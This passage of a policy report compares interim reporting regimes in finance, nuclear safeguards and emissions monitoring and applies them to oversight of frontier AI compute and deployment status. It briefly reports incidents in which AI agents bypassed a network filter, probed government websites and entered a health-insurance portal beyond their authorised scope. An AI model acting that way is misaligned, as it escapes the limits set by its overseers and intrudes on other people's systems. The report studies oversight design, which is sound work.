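| 7 August | OpenAI says it has paused internal work on Astra that does not meet stricter controls | Nothing |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment; its largest planned run is also on hold | Nothing |
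| 28 August | The largest run restarts | At most, the run's current status |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra goes to a limited set of organisations, with wider access due within days | Released, without the stages |
| 20 September | An agent in a training run gets past a network filter and queries an outside chatbot; OpenAI stops the run | One stopped run |
| By 25 September | OpenAI says it will pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Paused |
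| 28 September | Press reports say that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing, unless the list includes unreleased models |

The most serious omission is the restart on 28 August. If the September pause covered the largest run, as its wording suggests, lists from mid-August and 30 September would both show that run as on hold. They would omit up to four weeks of training, enough time for the example cluster to perform nearly 10²⁶ FLOP.

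A quarterly report that listed every change with its date would include all of this, but with 15 days to file, it would not reach the regulator until 15 October. That is 87 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, 48 days after the largest run restarted and 42 days after Astra's release began.

SB 53 would have required transparency reports for the two releases, assuming both models were above 10²⁶ operations. It would not have required one for GPT-6.1 Astra, which never reached customers. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. Regulators have more reason to ask about such a model than about most released ones. The word "shelved" describes only the plan to sell it, so staff might have lost access the same day or kept using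 the model for months.

A status report should also give the reason for each pause, because the reason affects what has to happen before a restart. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), linked the September pause to summer incidents involving US government websites. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked it to the agent that got past the network filter on 20 September. A faulty filter may take days to fix, whereas a tendency to probe other people's systems could require retraining.

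The quarter also included late news of an incident in June, when OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the EU's AI Office.

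A quarterly report for April to June could not have included the breach, because the company did not yet know about it. The July to September report could have included it, but would have arrived five weeks after OpenAI told the Australian government directly. Incident reports therefore need separate dates for the event, its discovery and each notification, and the company should correct an earlier quarter's report when it learns something new about that quarter.

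Even an immediate report to California would not have solved the problem for Australia, because SB 53 requires companies to report to the state, not to the owner of the system that a model has entered. The breach probably did not qualify for reporting anyway, since it involved no death or injury. If it had qualified, a report on 10 September would have been on time for any discovery from 26 August onwards, because the law allows 15 days from discovery. A status form can record whether the company has told the owner, which would at least let the regulator see a long delay.

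### A minimal status form

A usable form can fit on one page per model. The company would file a new version within a few days of any change to a model's access, permissions or pause status, and a complete set every month even if nothing had changed. It would start reporting a model once the model passed either of the thresholds suggested earlier for internal use, and short-lived variants could share one form. It would keep reporting withdrawn and shelved models until the next audit, so that no model could disappear between two reports.

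The regulator and the auditor would receive the whole form. The public could see the lines on customers and general release, and any pause that affected them, since customers will know about those changes anyway.

The entries below are for the invented developer from the opening section.

| Field | Entry on 30 September |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Public name, a fixed identifier for the weights, and the version it came from |
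| Staff access | Since 8 June; 600 employees |
| Outside testers | 6 July to 31 July; two organisations |
| Selected customers | Forty since 10 August; paused |
| General release | Never released; planned for December |
| Permissions | Can edit company code with a person's approval; no open internet access |
| Role in building other models | Has written training code for the next model since 1 July; cannot start a run |
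| Changes since last audit | Whole model is new since 31 January; code-editing tool added 1 August |
| Pauses | Customer access since 14 September, after the incident below; restart needs the safety lead's approval |
| Incidents | Happened 11 September; discovered 13 September; regulator and affected customer told 15 September |
| Expected changes | Customer access to resume in October |
| Responsible person | Name, position and date of signature |

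## Interim reports in company finance and banking

US public companies have filed reports between annual audits since 1955, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's market regulator, introduced a half-yearly form. Cohen, Downes and colleagues (2026) explain in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* that a quarterly form replaced it in 1970. Companies must also report certain events within days, and two senior officers must personally certify each quarterly and annual report.

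### Quarterly reports and event notices

A company files three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q and covers the fourth quarter in its audited annual report, Form 10-K. Each 10-Q is due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on the company's filing category, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). With a 40-day deadline, an event on 1 January may not appear in a quarterly report until 10 May.

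Form 10-Q contains a balance sheet and statements of income and cash flow, with figures from earlier periods for comparison. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of public companies, cites an accounting rule under which readers of interim figures are presumed to have read the latest annual report. A 10-Q therefore only has to update that report, so it can be short.

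Companies use Form 8-K to report urgent news, generally within four business days of a listed event such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of a director. Whether a company has changed its auditor is clear, but some items require judgement. After a cyberattack, the company must decide without unreasonable delay whether the attack was material, and the four business days run from a decision that it was.

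AI rules rely more heavily on the word "material". A regulator could replace some of that wording with named events, such as pausing customers' access to a model, stopping a training run after an incident, or letting a model start training runs by itself.

A company must file a Form 8-K within four business days if it concludes that investors should no longer rely on financial statements it has already issued, or if its auditor tells it that an earlier audit report or interim review is no longer reliable. This requirement is close to the "live certification" proposed for AI audits, and it has worked as a routine filing for years.

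### What an auditor's review consists of

Before a company files a 10-Q, an independent accountant has to review it under a PCAOB standard called AS 4105. PCAOB's *AU Section 722, Interim Financial Information*, the predecessor of that standard, describes the work. The reviewer:

- reads the papers from the last audit, including any errors the auditor found;
- compares the quarter with the previous quarter and with the same quarter a year earlier;
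- checks whether related figures fit together, including figures from outside the accounts;
- compares the results with what the reviewer expected, and breaks revenue down by month and by product line or business segment;
- asks managers about anything unusual and about changes in the business or its controls.

The reviewer does not normally inspect warehouse stock, ask a bank to confirm a balance, test whether controls work, or look for evidence to back up managers' answers. The reviewer can still notice that sales doubled while deliveries stayed flat, but will probably miss an invented sale that keeps revenue in line with last year's.

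The conclusion is correspondingly weak. In the model report in PCAOB's *AS 4105 ARM Amendment*, the reviewer says it is "not aware of any material modifications" that the figures need. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents US auditors, has acknowledged that readers may misunderstand such statements. In a letter to the PCAOB, CAQ (2022) said the risk may be lower with a full examination, which gives the same level of assurance as an audit.

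Reviews are cheaper than audits partly because the reviewer usually knows the company already. The international standard for reviews of interim reports is written for the auditor of the company's annual accounts. IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Review Engagements (ISRE) 2410 (Revised)* (2026) would update that standard.

A similar review would suit a monthly or quarterly compute report. The reviewer could compare each total with the previous one, with the number of chips and with the number of tokens processed, then ask about anything that didn't fit. This would have caught the utilisation error in the earlier ledger, but it would not find a training run on a cluster that the company had left out of all its records.

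The reviewer should also be careful when comparing results with the company's own budgets and forecasts. The PCAOB gives accountants the same warning, because managers can adjust budgets and forecasts to match the results they want. An exact match between the reported compute total and the plan is therefore only weak evidence that the total is right.

### The officers who sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 of the Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. Each officer states that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls. They must tell the auditor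 and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by people with a significant role in them.

Section 906 of the same act requires another certification and adds criminal penalties. An officer who knowingly certifies a non-compliant report faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification is wilful.

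Proving what an officer knew is difficult. The first chief executive tried for false certification was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company whose staff had inflated its profits by billions of dollars. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and several testified against him, but in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Having to sign is more useful before a report goes out, because it gives the officer a reason to ask questions. In many large companies, the two officers protect themselves by having managers below them sign for their own parts of the report.

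For AI reports, the person who runs the computing clusters is probably a better second signer than the chief financial officer, because that person is more likely to know about a missing training run. They could sign with the chief executive. Managers in charge of research and product access could confirm their own entries first.

The duty to inform the auditor is also worth copying, since the Illinois act imposes no such duty between audits. If the signers had to confirm they had told the auditor about every unlisted run and every known fault in the compute logs, the auditor would learn of problems months earlier.

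### Evidence on reporting frequency

Critics of quarterly reports worry that managers will cut useful long-term spending to improve the next quarter's profit. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) tested this in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, using the period from 1950 to 1970, when US companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports at different times. They compared how investment changed at companies that started reporting more often with how it changed at companies whose reporting frequency stayed the same. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a recession.

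Companies that reported more frequently cut their annual net investment by about 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets, relative to the others. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is $15 million to $19 million a year. Efficiency and sales growth later fell at the companies that reported more frequently, which fits short-sighted cuts better than it fits closer scrutiny stopping managers from wasting money.

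A study of the UK for the CFA Institute Research Foundation, part of a professional body for investment analysts, found no such effect. In *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*, Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal (2017) examined what happened when the UK made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. The 2007 change had no material effect on companies' investment or research spending, but analysts covered more companies and forecast earnings more accurately. By the end of 2015, fewer than 10% of companies had stopped reporting quarterly. These companies lost some analyst coverage and didn't invest noticeably more than those that continued.

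The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The UK rule allowed a largely narrative statement without full quarterly accounts, so managers had less reason to worry about a single profit figure. The American change was more demanding, but it took place more than fifty years ago in a very different stock market, and some companies chose when to adopt it. The UK evidence on abolition is also thin because few companies stopped issuing the statements, and those that did chose to.

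The main reason to want frequent reports from AI developers is that they might expose misconduct sooner, but neither study measured this. Both studies do suggest being careful about what a frequent report contains. A published score for a model's capability or safety could become a target, as quarterly profit has, while compute totals and dated status changes are less likely to.

### The SEC's plan for half-yearly reports

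On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S. Quarterly reporting would remain the default, but a company could choose half-yearly reporting by ticking a box on its annual report. It could not switch back until its next annual report. According to Cohen and colleagues, the new form would contain the same kinds of information as a 10-Q and keep the auditor's review, the officers' certifications and the deadline of 40 or 45 days.

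Under semiannual reporting, an event on 1 January could stay out of a periodic report until 9 August, three months later than under current rules. ArentFox Schiff's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* points out that companies would still have to file an 8-K for material events in the meantime.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to give companies more flexibility and encourage more of them to go public. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the CFA Institute and two bodies representing financial advisers expect semi-annual reporting to widen information gaps and raise costs for clients. In *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026), four Wharton professors argue that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

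Most public comments opposed the proposal, but the share varies with which letters are counted. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a campaign page, claims more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed. C. Aubrey Smith Center's *Comment letter analyses* (2026) covers only the first 310 letters, up to 22 May. Of these, 89% objected, but only 40% of those the centre classed as substantive did.

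The savings may also be small. Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026) summarises an October conference where speakers warned that companies that kept publishing quarterly results might have to expand them. Cohen and colleagues expect many companies that choose the half-yearly form to keep releasing quarterly figures, at least at first. Many companies in the UK and the EU already report quarterly without having to, according to EIN Presswire's *The End of Quarterly Reporting in the United States?*.

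The rule was still a proposal on 23 November 2026, when A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) described the SEC's wider programme and said final rules were expected in early 2027.

Half-yearly reporting would also make it difficult for companies to raise money late in the year. When a company sells securities, its auditor usually writes a "comfort letter" to the banks handling the sale. Once 135 days have passed since the end of the last period audited or reviewed, the auditor can no longer state that nothing suggests certain later changes. After a review to 30 June, that limit falls on 12 November. On 3 November the PCAOB proposed a change to its comfort-letter standard that could make late-year sales easier (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Floats Change That Could Aid Semiannual Reporting*).

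An AI audit could have a similar limit. If no one had reviewed an interim report within a set number of days, the auditor would stop telling customers that nothing had come to its attention since the audit. The limit would have to be well under 135 days, because the example cluster could complete four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

### Window dressing and daily averages

A bank that reports its balance sheet on one known date can make it look stronger for that date, a practice called window dressing. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, did this using Repo 105 transactions.

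In an ordinary repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later. Accountants treat this as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet. Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash and used the larger margin to justify recording a sale. It then repaid other debts with the cash, which shrank its balance sheet. Soon after the quarter ended, it borrowed again to buy the securities back.

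Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, published the amounts in his 2010 report. Leverage here means net assets divided by tangible equity, so a bank with higher leverage is riskier.

| Quarter-end | Removed by Repo 105 | Reported leverage | Leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| 29 February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
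| 31 May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, had reviewed both of the 2008 quarterly reports, and Lehman's officers had certified them. Neither safeguard stopped the practice.

Reporting daily averages would have made Repo 105 much less useful. If the May transactions stayed open for ten days of a 91-day quarter, they would have reduced Lehman's average balance sheet by only about $5.5 billion. Lehman would have needed to keep them open all quarter to get the full benefit, and the cost would have risen each day.

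Banks respond to whether a requirement applies to daily averages or only to quarter-end figures. American banks calculate one of their main leverage ratios, the supplementary leverage ratio, using daily averages of their balance-sheet assets, while many foreign banks long had to meet requirements only on the last day of the quarter. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, used daily records from July 2008 to July 2014 and found that non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one large part of the US repo market at each quarter-end. In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded by requiring large banks to disclose leverage ratios that use daily averages for repos.

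The SEC has proposed a similar change to how it sorts companies by size. It now uses the market value of a company's publicly held shares on a single day. Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026) describes the proposal, which would use the average share price over ten trading days instead.

A developer could window-dress the number of chips assigned to training in this way, but not a model's total training compute, because that total never falls. Suppose it moves 60,000 of its 100,000 chips to customer service for the last two days of a 30-day month. A month-end report would show 40,000 chips in training, while the daily average would be 96,000.

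But averages can hide short bursts. If all 100,000 chips train a model for three days and do no training for the rest of the month, the monthly average is only 10,000 chips, even though the run passes the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute report should therefore give the average, the peak and the total. An average means little for facts such as whether a model is paused, so the report also needs a dated log of changes.

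### Bridge letters between security audits

Technology companies have a much simpler way to cover the time between audits. Many business customers ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the supplier's controls over matters such as security and privacy. For a Type 2 report, the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. If that period ends on 30 September and a customer needs evidence up to 31 December, the supplier can write a bridge letter for the missing three months.

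In a signed bridge letter, the supplier's management names the last report, gives the dates of the gap and says whether the supplier knows of any material changes to its controls. The accountant who wrote the report does no new work and gives no assurance about the gap. By convention, bridge letters cover up to about three months, after which customers expect a new report.

A bridge letter's assurance that nothing material has changed works tolerably for controls such as door locks and password rules, which seldom change much in three months. In the same period, a frontier developer could release a new model, train its successor and give both new permissions, and the assurance would depend mostly on how the company defined "material". An AI bridge letter should list each training run and change of deployment status since the audit, with dates, so that the customer can decide which ones matter.

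### The missing accounting standard

The reviewer of a 10-Q compares it with generally accepted accounting principles, which include detailed rules on matters such as when a company may record a sale. Lehman exploited these rules despite their detail. AI has no equivalent rules for compute or deployment status, so a reviewer would have no agreed standard for deciding whether a report needed material modifications.

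In the earlier ledger, whether the model was above the Illinois threshold depended on which reinforcement-learning compute was counted, and either total could pass a review. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines are the nearest thing to a standard for counting compute. Reporting of deployment status is even less standardized, since developers mostly decide for themselves what counts as a material change.

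Reviewers also lack experience with these companies. A 10-Q review builds on a completed annual audit, but the first compulsory AI audits in Illinois will not start until 2028. Until then, a reviewer would have no earlier audit papers to read and no audited figures to compare with the new ones.

Another type of accounting engagement, called agreed-upon procedures, would suit these conditions better. The accountant carries out a fixed list of checks and reports the result of each, without an overall conclusion. Under the PCAOB's standard on comfort letters, some readers who do not qualify for even limited assurance receive a similar report, with a warning that the checks might miss material errors. For a compute report, the accountant might write that the chip-hours for March differed from the cluster's scheduling log by 0.4%, and that two of the nine training jobs in the log were missing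 from the list of runs. A regulator could act on these findings before anyone had settled how to count synthetic data.

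## Interim reports on nuclear material and emissions

Nuclear safeguards and air-pollution rules both rely on regular reports of a physical quantity, such as kilograms of plutonium or tons of sulphur dioxide. An inspector can weigh stored plutonium months later, but smoke disperses within minutes, so pollution regulators depend on instruments that were working when it was emitted. Compute is more like smoke in this respect, although most proposals for tracking it borrow from nuclear safeguards.

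### What a country reports about its nuclear material

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to build any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then checks that they are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. The model for its agreements with them is IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Each country divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", where it can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. It then sends the agency several kinds of report:

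- An **initial report** lists all the nuclear material that the agreement covers. It is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect.
- An **inventory change report** lists receipts, shipments, losses and other changes. It is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened.
- A **material balance report** follows each physical inventory, when the plant's operator measures everything on site. It is due within 30 days of the inventory.
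- A **special report** is due without delay if an unusual incident suggests a loss above an agreed limit. It is also due if the containment has changed unexpectedly, so that someone could now remove material without permission.

The last of these duties can apply even when no nuclear material is missing, whereas California's AI law covers stolen model weights only if someone dies or is injured. An equivalent of the nuclear rule would require a developer to report that the access controls on its model weights had failed, even if no one had copied the weights.

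Several smaller rules would also suit AI reports. A correction must identify the entry it replaces. Notes attached to an inventory change report explain the changes and describe planned operations, including the next physical inventory. Twice a year, the agency sends the country a statement of how much material it should have, based on its reports, so both can spot discrepancies early. In the AI rules and proposals described so far, information mostly goes one way, from the company to the regulator.

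The agreement also covers exports split into smaller shipments. A country must give notice of an export above one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to highly enriched uranium. It must also give notice of several smaller shipments to the same country within three months if they add up to more than that. The cumulative test suggested earlier for small model updates works the same way.

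### Closing the balance

After a physical inventory, the operator compares the amount on site with the amount that the records say should be there. The difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF. IAEA (2022), a glossary of safeguards terms, gives an equation for it, which in words is:

*MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 70 kg. Its records imply a stock of 90 kg, but the operator measures 89.4 kg:

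(100 + 60 − 70) − 89.4 = 0.6 kg

At a plant that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. At a plant that processes powders, liquids or gases, some difference is normal because every measurement has an error. If each of the four figures above has a standard error of 0.2 kg, and the errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4 kg. Inspectors typically treat a difference as significant if it exceeds two or three times the combined error (0.8 kg or 1.2 kg here). The missing 0.6 kg is therefore no evidence of theft, but inspectors would need an explanation for 1.5 kg.

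The same percentage error matters much more at a large plant. The IAEA glossary gives an expected error of 1% for closing the material balance at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. If such a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and the error applies to that whole amount, the standard error is 8 kg. The agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb with that much plutonium. If the alarm threshold is twice the standard error, a real loss of 8 kg would trigger the alarm only about one time in six.

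Closing the balance every month would help detect a sudden theft. The plant processes about 67 kg a month, so a 1% error is only 0.67 kg and a loss of 8 kg would be obvious. This leaves out the error in measuring material inside the equipment at each month-end, which can be large. However, a thief could take 0.67 kg a month for a year, about 8 kg in total, while staying within the 1% error each month.

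Whether twelve monthly balances would expose the slow theft depends on the kind of error. If the errors vary randomly from month to month, they partly cancel, leaving a combined error of about 2.3 kg against a total loss of 8 kg. But if the same scale reads 1% wrong every month, the errors add up to 8 kg again, and the loss is as hard to detect as in the annual balance. The utilisation error in the earlier compute ledger was of the second kind, so filing more often would not have reduced it.

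Someone can also hide a loss by leaving the missing material on the records, which an inspector can discover only by measuring the containers. Or they can overstate waste or other removals until the records balance. Safeguards specialists call such entries "MUF tuners", and inspectors have to verify them as carefully as the stock itself.

### How much material, and how soon

The agency plans its checks around two numbers. A **significant quantity** is roughly how much material could be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for unavoidable losses in manufacture. **Conversion time** is how long a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. This estimate assumes that the country has already built the necessary plants, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear parts.

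The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary also sets timeliness goals, which are target times for detecting a sudden diversion of a significant quantity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unused plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
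| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For most materials, the goal falls within the conversion time or close to it. For metal, the goal is much longer than the conversion time, so a well-prepared country could finish the parts about three weeks before the agency expected to notice. The goals are a compromise between how fast a country could make the parts and how many inspections countries will accept and the agency can afford.

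The written reports are slower still. A country that ships plutonium on 1 January has until 2 March, 60 days later, to send its inventory change report. Early warning therefore has to come from inspections, and inspectors use the reports mainly to know what they should expect to find. A regulator that copied the monthly nuclear reports without the inspections would lose that early warning.

These fixed goals applied to countries where the agency had not concluded that all nuclear material was declared and in peaceful use. Where it had reached that conclusion, it could accept longer detection times. It now draws up a plan for each country, based on the country's nuclear industry, its cooperation and the agency's experience there. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer file less often once inspectors had confirmed that its list of clusters was complete.

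### Inspections between physical inventories

In an **interim inventory verification**, inspectors check the stock partway through a balance period, before the next full inventory. For routine inspections, INFCIRC/153 requires at least 24 hours' notice at most plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. The agency may also carry out some randomly chosen routine inspections without notice.

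Short notice makes it harder for an operator to hide missing material by borrowing some from another plant, showing it to inspectors and sending it back. Lehman Brothers did something similar when it improved its balance sheet for a few days each quarter. Inspectors can counter such borrowing by visiting both plants at the same time. At fuel fabrication plants, they can instead use short notice random inspections together with "mailbox declarations".

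The operator files these declarations in a secure electronic mailbox, perhaps every day, with figures for receipts, material in process, finished fuel and shipments. It does not know when inspectors will come, so it has to commit to figures that they may check the next day. The declarations supplement the country's formal reports.

This arrangement would suit AI developers well. A company could deposit a daily compute total and a list of active runs, which the regulator would open only for a random check or after an incident. The regulator would not have to review every day's figures, and the company could not change them later.

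INFCIRC/153 also limits the burden on operators. The maximum routine inspection effort at a plant that handles plutonium or more highly enriched uranium is

*30 × √E inspector-days a year,*

where E is the larger of the plant's stock and annual throughput in effective kilograms. A plant with 400 kg of plutonium may receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, and one with 1,600 kg up to 1,200. Four times as much material therefore brings only twice as much inspection. The minimum ceiling for such plants is 450 days, while the average for a country's reactors is limited to 50 days each. Routine inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" and examine the records, although the agency can seek wider access through a special inspection if the country's information is inadequate.

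For many years, this system mainly tested whether declared material was still where it should be. The agency strengthened it in the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some countries that had full agreements. Under the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement, countries disclose more about their nuclear industries and inspectors can visit more places. Countries have to write "nothing to declare" where that is the answer, so they can't leave a difficult question blank. Compute reporting can have the same weakness as the earlier system, because the balance for one cluster can close while the company trains a model on another, undeclared cluster.

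### Hourly records from power plants

American power plants report sulphur dioxide emissions under 40 CFR Part 75, a federal regulation that supports the Acid Rain Program. Congress created the programme in 1990 and required plants to hold an allowance for each ton they emit. Because plants can buy and sell allowances, a plant saves money if its monitor reads low.

The plant's owner installs instruments that continuously sample the gas in the smokestack, and software turns the readings into hourly averages. An hourly average normally requires at least one valid reading in each 15-minute period. The owner sends the hourly data electronically to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The EPA therefore gets the data late, but the data are detailed, with about 2,200 hourly entries for a plant that runs throughout the quarter.

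The owner must also keep testing the instruments. Every day, the monitor measures gases of known concentration. In most quarters, a longer test checks its accuracy at low, medium and high concentrations. Once or twice a year, testers take separate measurements in the stack with a reference method and compare the results with the monitor's. If the monitor fails a required test, its readings are invalid until it passes.

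Part 75 (EPA, 2021) covers "out-of-control periods" and adjustments for bias. If a monitor reads consistently low against the reference method, the owner must multiply later readings by a correction factor. There is no matching reduction for a monitor that reads high, so the owner has a good reason to fix it. This rule addresses the kind of repeated error that does not average out in monthly nuclear balances.

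### Substitute values for missing readings

Part 75 fills each hour of missing monitor data with a substitute value so that a plant does not benefit when its monitor breaks down. The value depends on the length of the gap and on how reliable the monitor has been. eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* requires the owner to start calculating availability as soon as the monitor is certified. Availability is the percentage of the plant's operating hours with valid data, normally over the last 8,760 operating hours, or one year of continuous operation.

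The table gives the standard rules for sulphur dioxide. The last column applies them to a hypothetical plant that measured 200 parts per million just before and after the gap. "Recent" means the last 720 hours of valid readings.

| Availability | Length of gap | Substitute for each missing hour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after | 200 |
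| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of recent readings, or that average if higher | 260 |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after | 200 |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of recent readings, or that average if higher | 300 |
| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest recent reading | 400 |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the plant could produce | 1,500 |

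In the top tier, the harsher value applies to every hour of a gap longer than 24 hours, according to the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations). For the invented plant, a 24-hour gap adds 24 × 200 = 4,800 to the sum of its hourly readings, and a 25-hour gap adds 25 × 260 = 6,500. The 25th hour therefore adds 1,700, more than eight times as much as a normal hour, which gives the owner a strong reason to repair the monitor within a day.

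Short gaps are the weak point because if emissions rose during a gap and fell again before it ended, the average of the hours on either side would be too low. An owner with a reliable monitor could lose up to 438 hours of data in a full year of operation and stay at 95% availability. Part 75 requires the monitor to run whenever the plant does, so switching it off on purpose would break the rule, but officials would have to prove that the owner did so.

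A second source of evidence can reduce or remove the penalty for missing data. The owner does not need substitute values for hours covered by a certified backup monitor, according to the eCFR. Operating records can also help at plants with pollution controls such as scrubbers. Under the section reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Units with add-on emission controls*, an owner in the 80% to 90% tier may replace the highest recent reading if those records show that the controls were working properly.

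An owner cannot calculate a percentile for a new monitor that has no earlier valid readings, and must use the maximum potential concentration instead, according to J. J. Keller's *Initial missing data procedures*.

### Pollution on unmonitored days

Many outdoor stations that measure particles in American city air have sampled only one day in six, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance. Local businesses and officials can therefore know which days will count towards the area's compliance with federal standards.

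*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) tested whether air pollution differs between monitored and unmonitored days. Ground stations recorded nothing on five of every six days, so the study used satellite measurements of particles over the same areas, which cover all six. Pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The difference came from short-term reductions on monitored days, especially when an area was at high risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions.

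The 1.6% difference is small, but it is an average over whole areas, where most drivers and many businesses don't know or care about the schedule. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the sampling schedule makes other explanations less likely. An AI developer has much more control over its clusters than a city has over its air, so it could respond more strongly to a known date. For example, it could remove a model's permission to start training runs the day before each status report and restore it the day after. Continuous access logs or random reporting dates would make this much harder.

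### Applying these rules to compute

Chip-hours can be balanced in much the same way as nuclear material. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, which the developer can divide among training, research, customer service, maintenance and idle time. Any hours left over are unexplained. The chips are countable items, so their number should match the records exactly, but measurements of the operations they perform will always involve some error, as with powder in a processing plant. Maintenance and idle time are the obvious equivalents of MUF tuners, because a company could overstate them to hide a training run.

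At large clusters, as at large nuclear plants, a small percentage error can be a large absolute amount. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster performs about 10²⁶ FLOP a month, so a 1% error is 10²⁴ FLOP. On a cluster ten times larger, a 1% error is 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to hide the training of a model at the EU threshold. A regulator that allows a fixed percentage error should therefore also set a limit in FLOP.

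The interval between AI compute reports can also be tied to speed, but it has to change because clusters keep growing. The estimated conversion times for nuclear material, by contrast, are the same in the 2001 and 2022 glossaries. The rule could set the interval by dividing a reporting threshold by the most compute that the developer's declared clusters can perform in a day, and recalculate it whenever the developer adds chips.

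Part 75's penalty for missing data may be its most useful feature to copy. If a developer lost its logs for a few hours, it could fill the gap with the average utilisation before and after it. For a longer gap, it would have to use a high recent value. For a very long gap, or a new cluster without records, it would have to use the chips' peak speed. Ten missing days on the example cluster would count as 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation but 8.6 × 10²⁵ at peak. Twelve days at peak would alone exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Electricity records could reduce the penalty, as a scrubber's operating records do under Part 75.

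A smokestack monitor measures one plant, but missing operations on a cluster could belong to any of several models. The simplest answer is to assign them all to the model that already has the highest total. This would sometimes be unfair, but the developer could avoid it by keeping a backup log.

AI training has no counterpart to the closing stock of nuclear material. An inspector who doubts a nuclear plant's records for March can weigh its plutonium in June, but a finished computation leaves no material to measure. The model's file shows how many parameters it has, but not how many tokens it processed, how many attempts it made during reinforcement learning or how many abandoned versions came before it. A physical inventory of the chips can confirm the cluster's capacity, but not how that capacity was used.

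For that reason, the developer has to secure its logs during the training run, and someone has to test the software that produces them. As with the daily gas test, the developer could regularly run a short job with a known number of operations and compare that number with the log. If the log were consistently too low, the developer would have to correct its later totals upwards.

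## Checking a report against independent evidence

Even well-tested logs come from the developer, so a regulator or auditor also needs evidence that the developer can't easily change. The easiest to get is in records that other companies already keep, such as invoices and electricity bills. Inspecting the chips themselves gives stronger evidence but requires trained inspectors and technology that is partly unfinished. It makes sense to check every report against the outside records, and to inspect chips only for a random sample of reports and for those that don't match the records.

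### What cloud providers know

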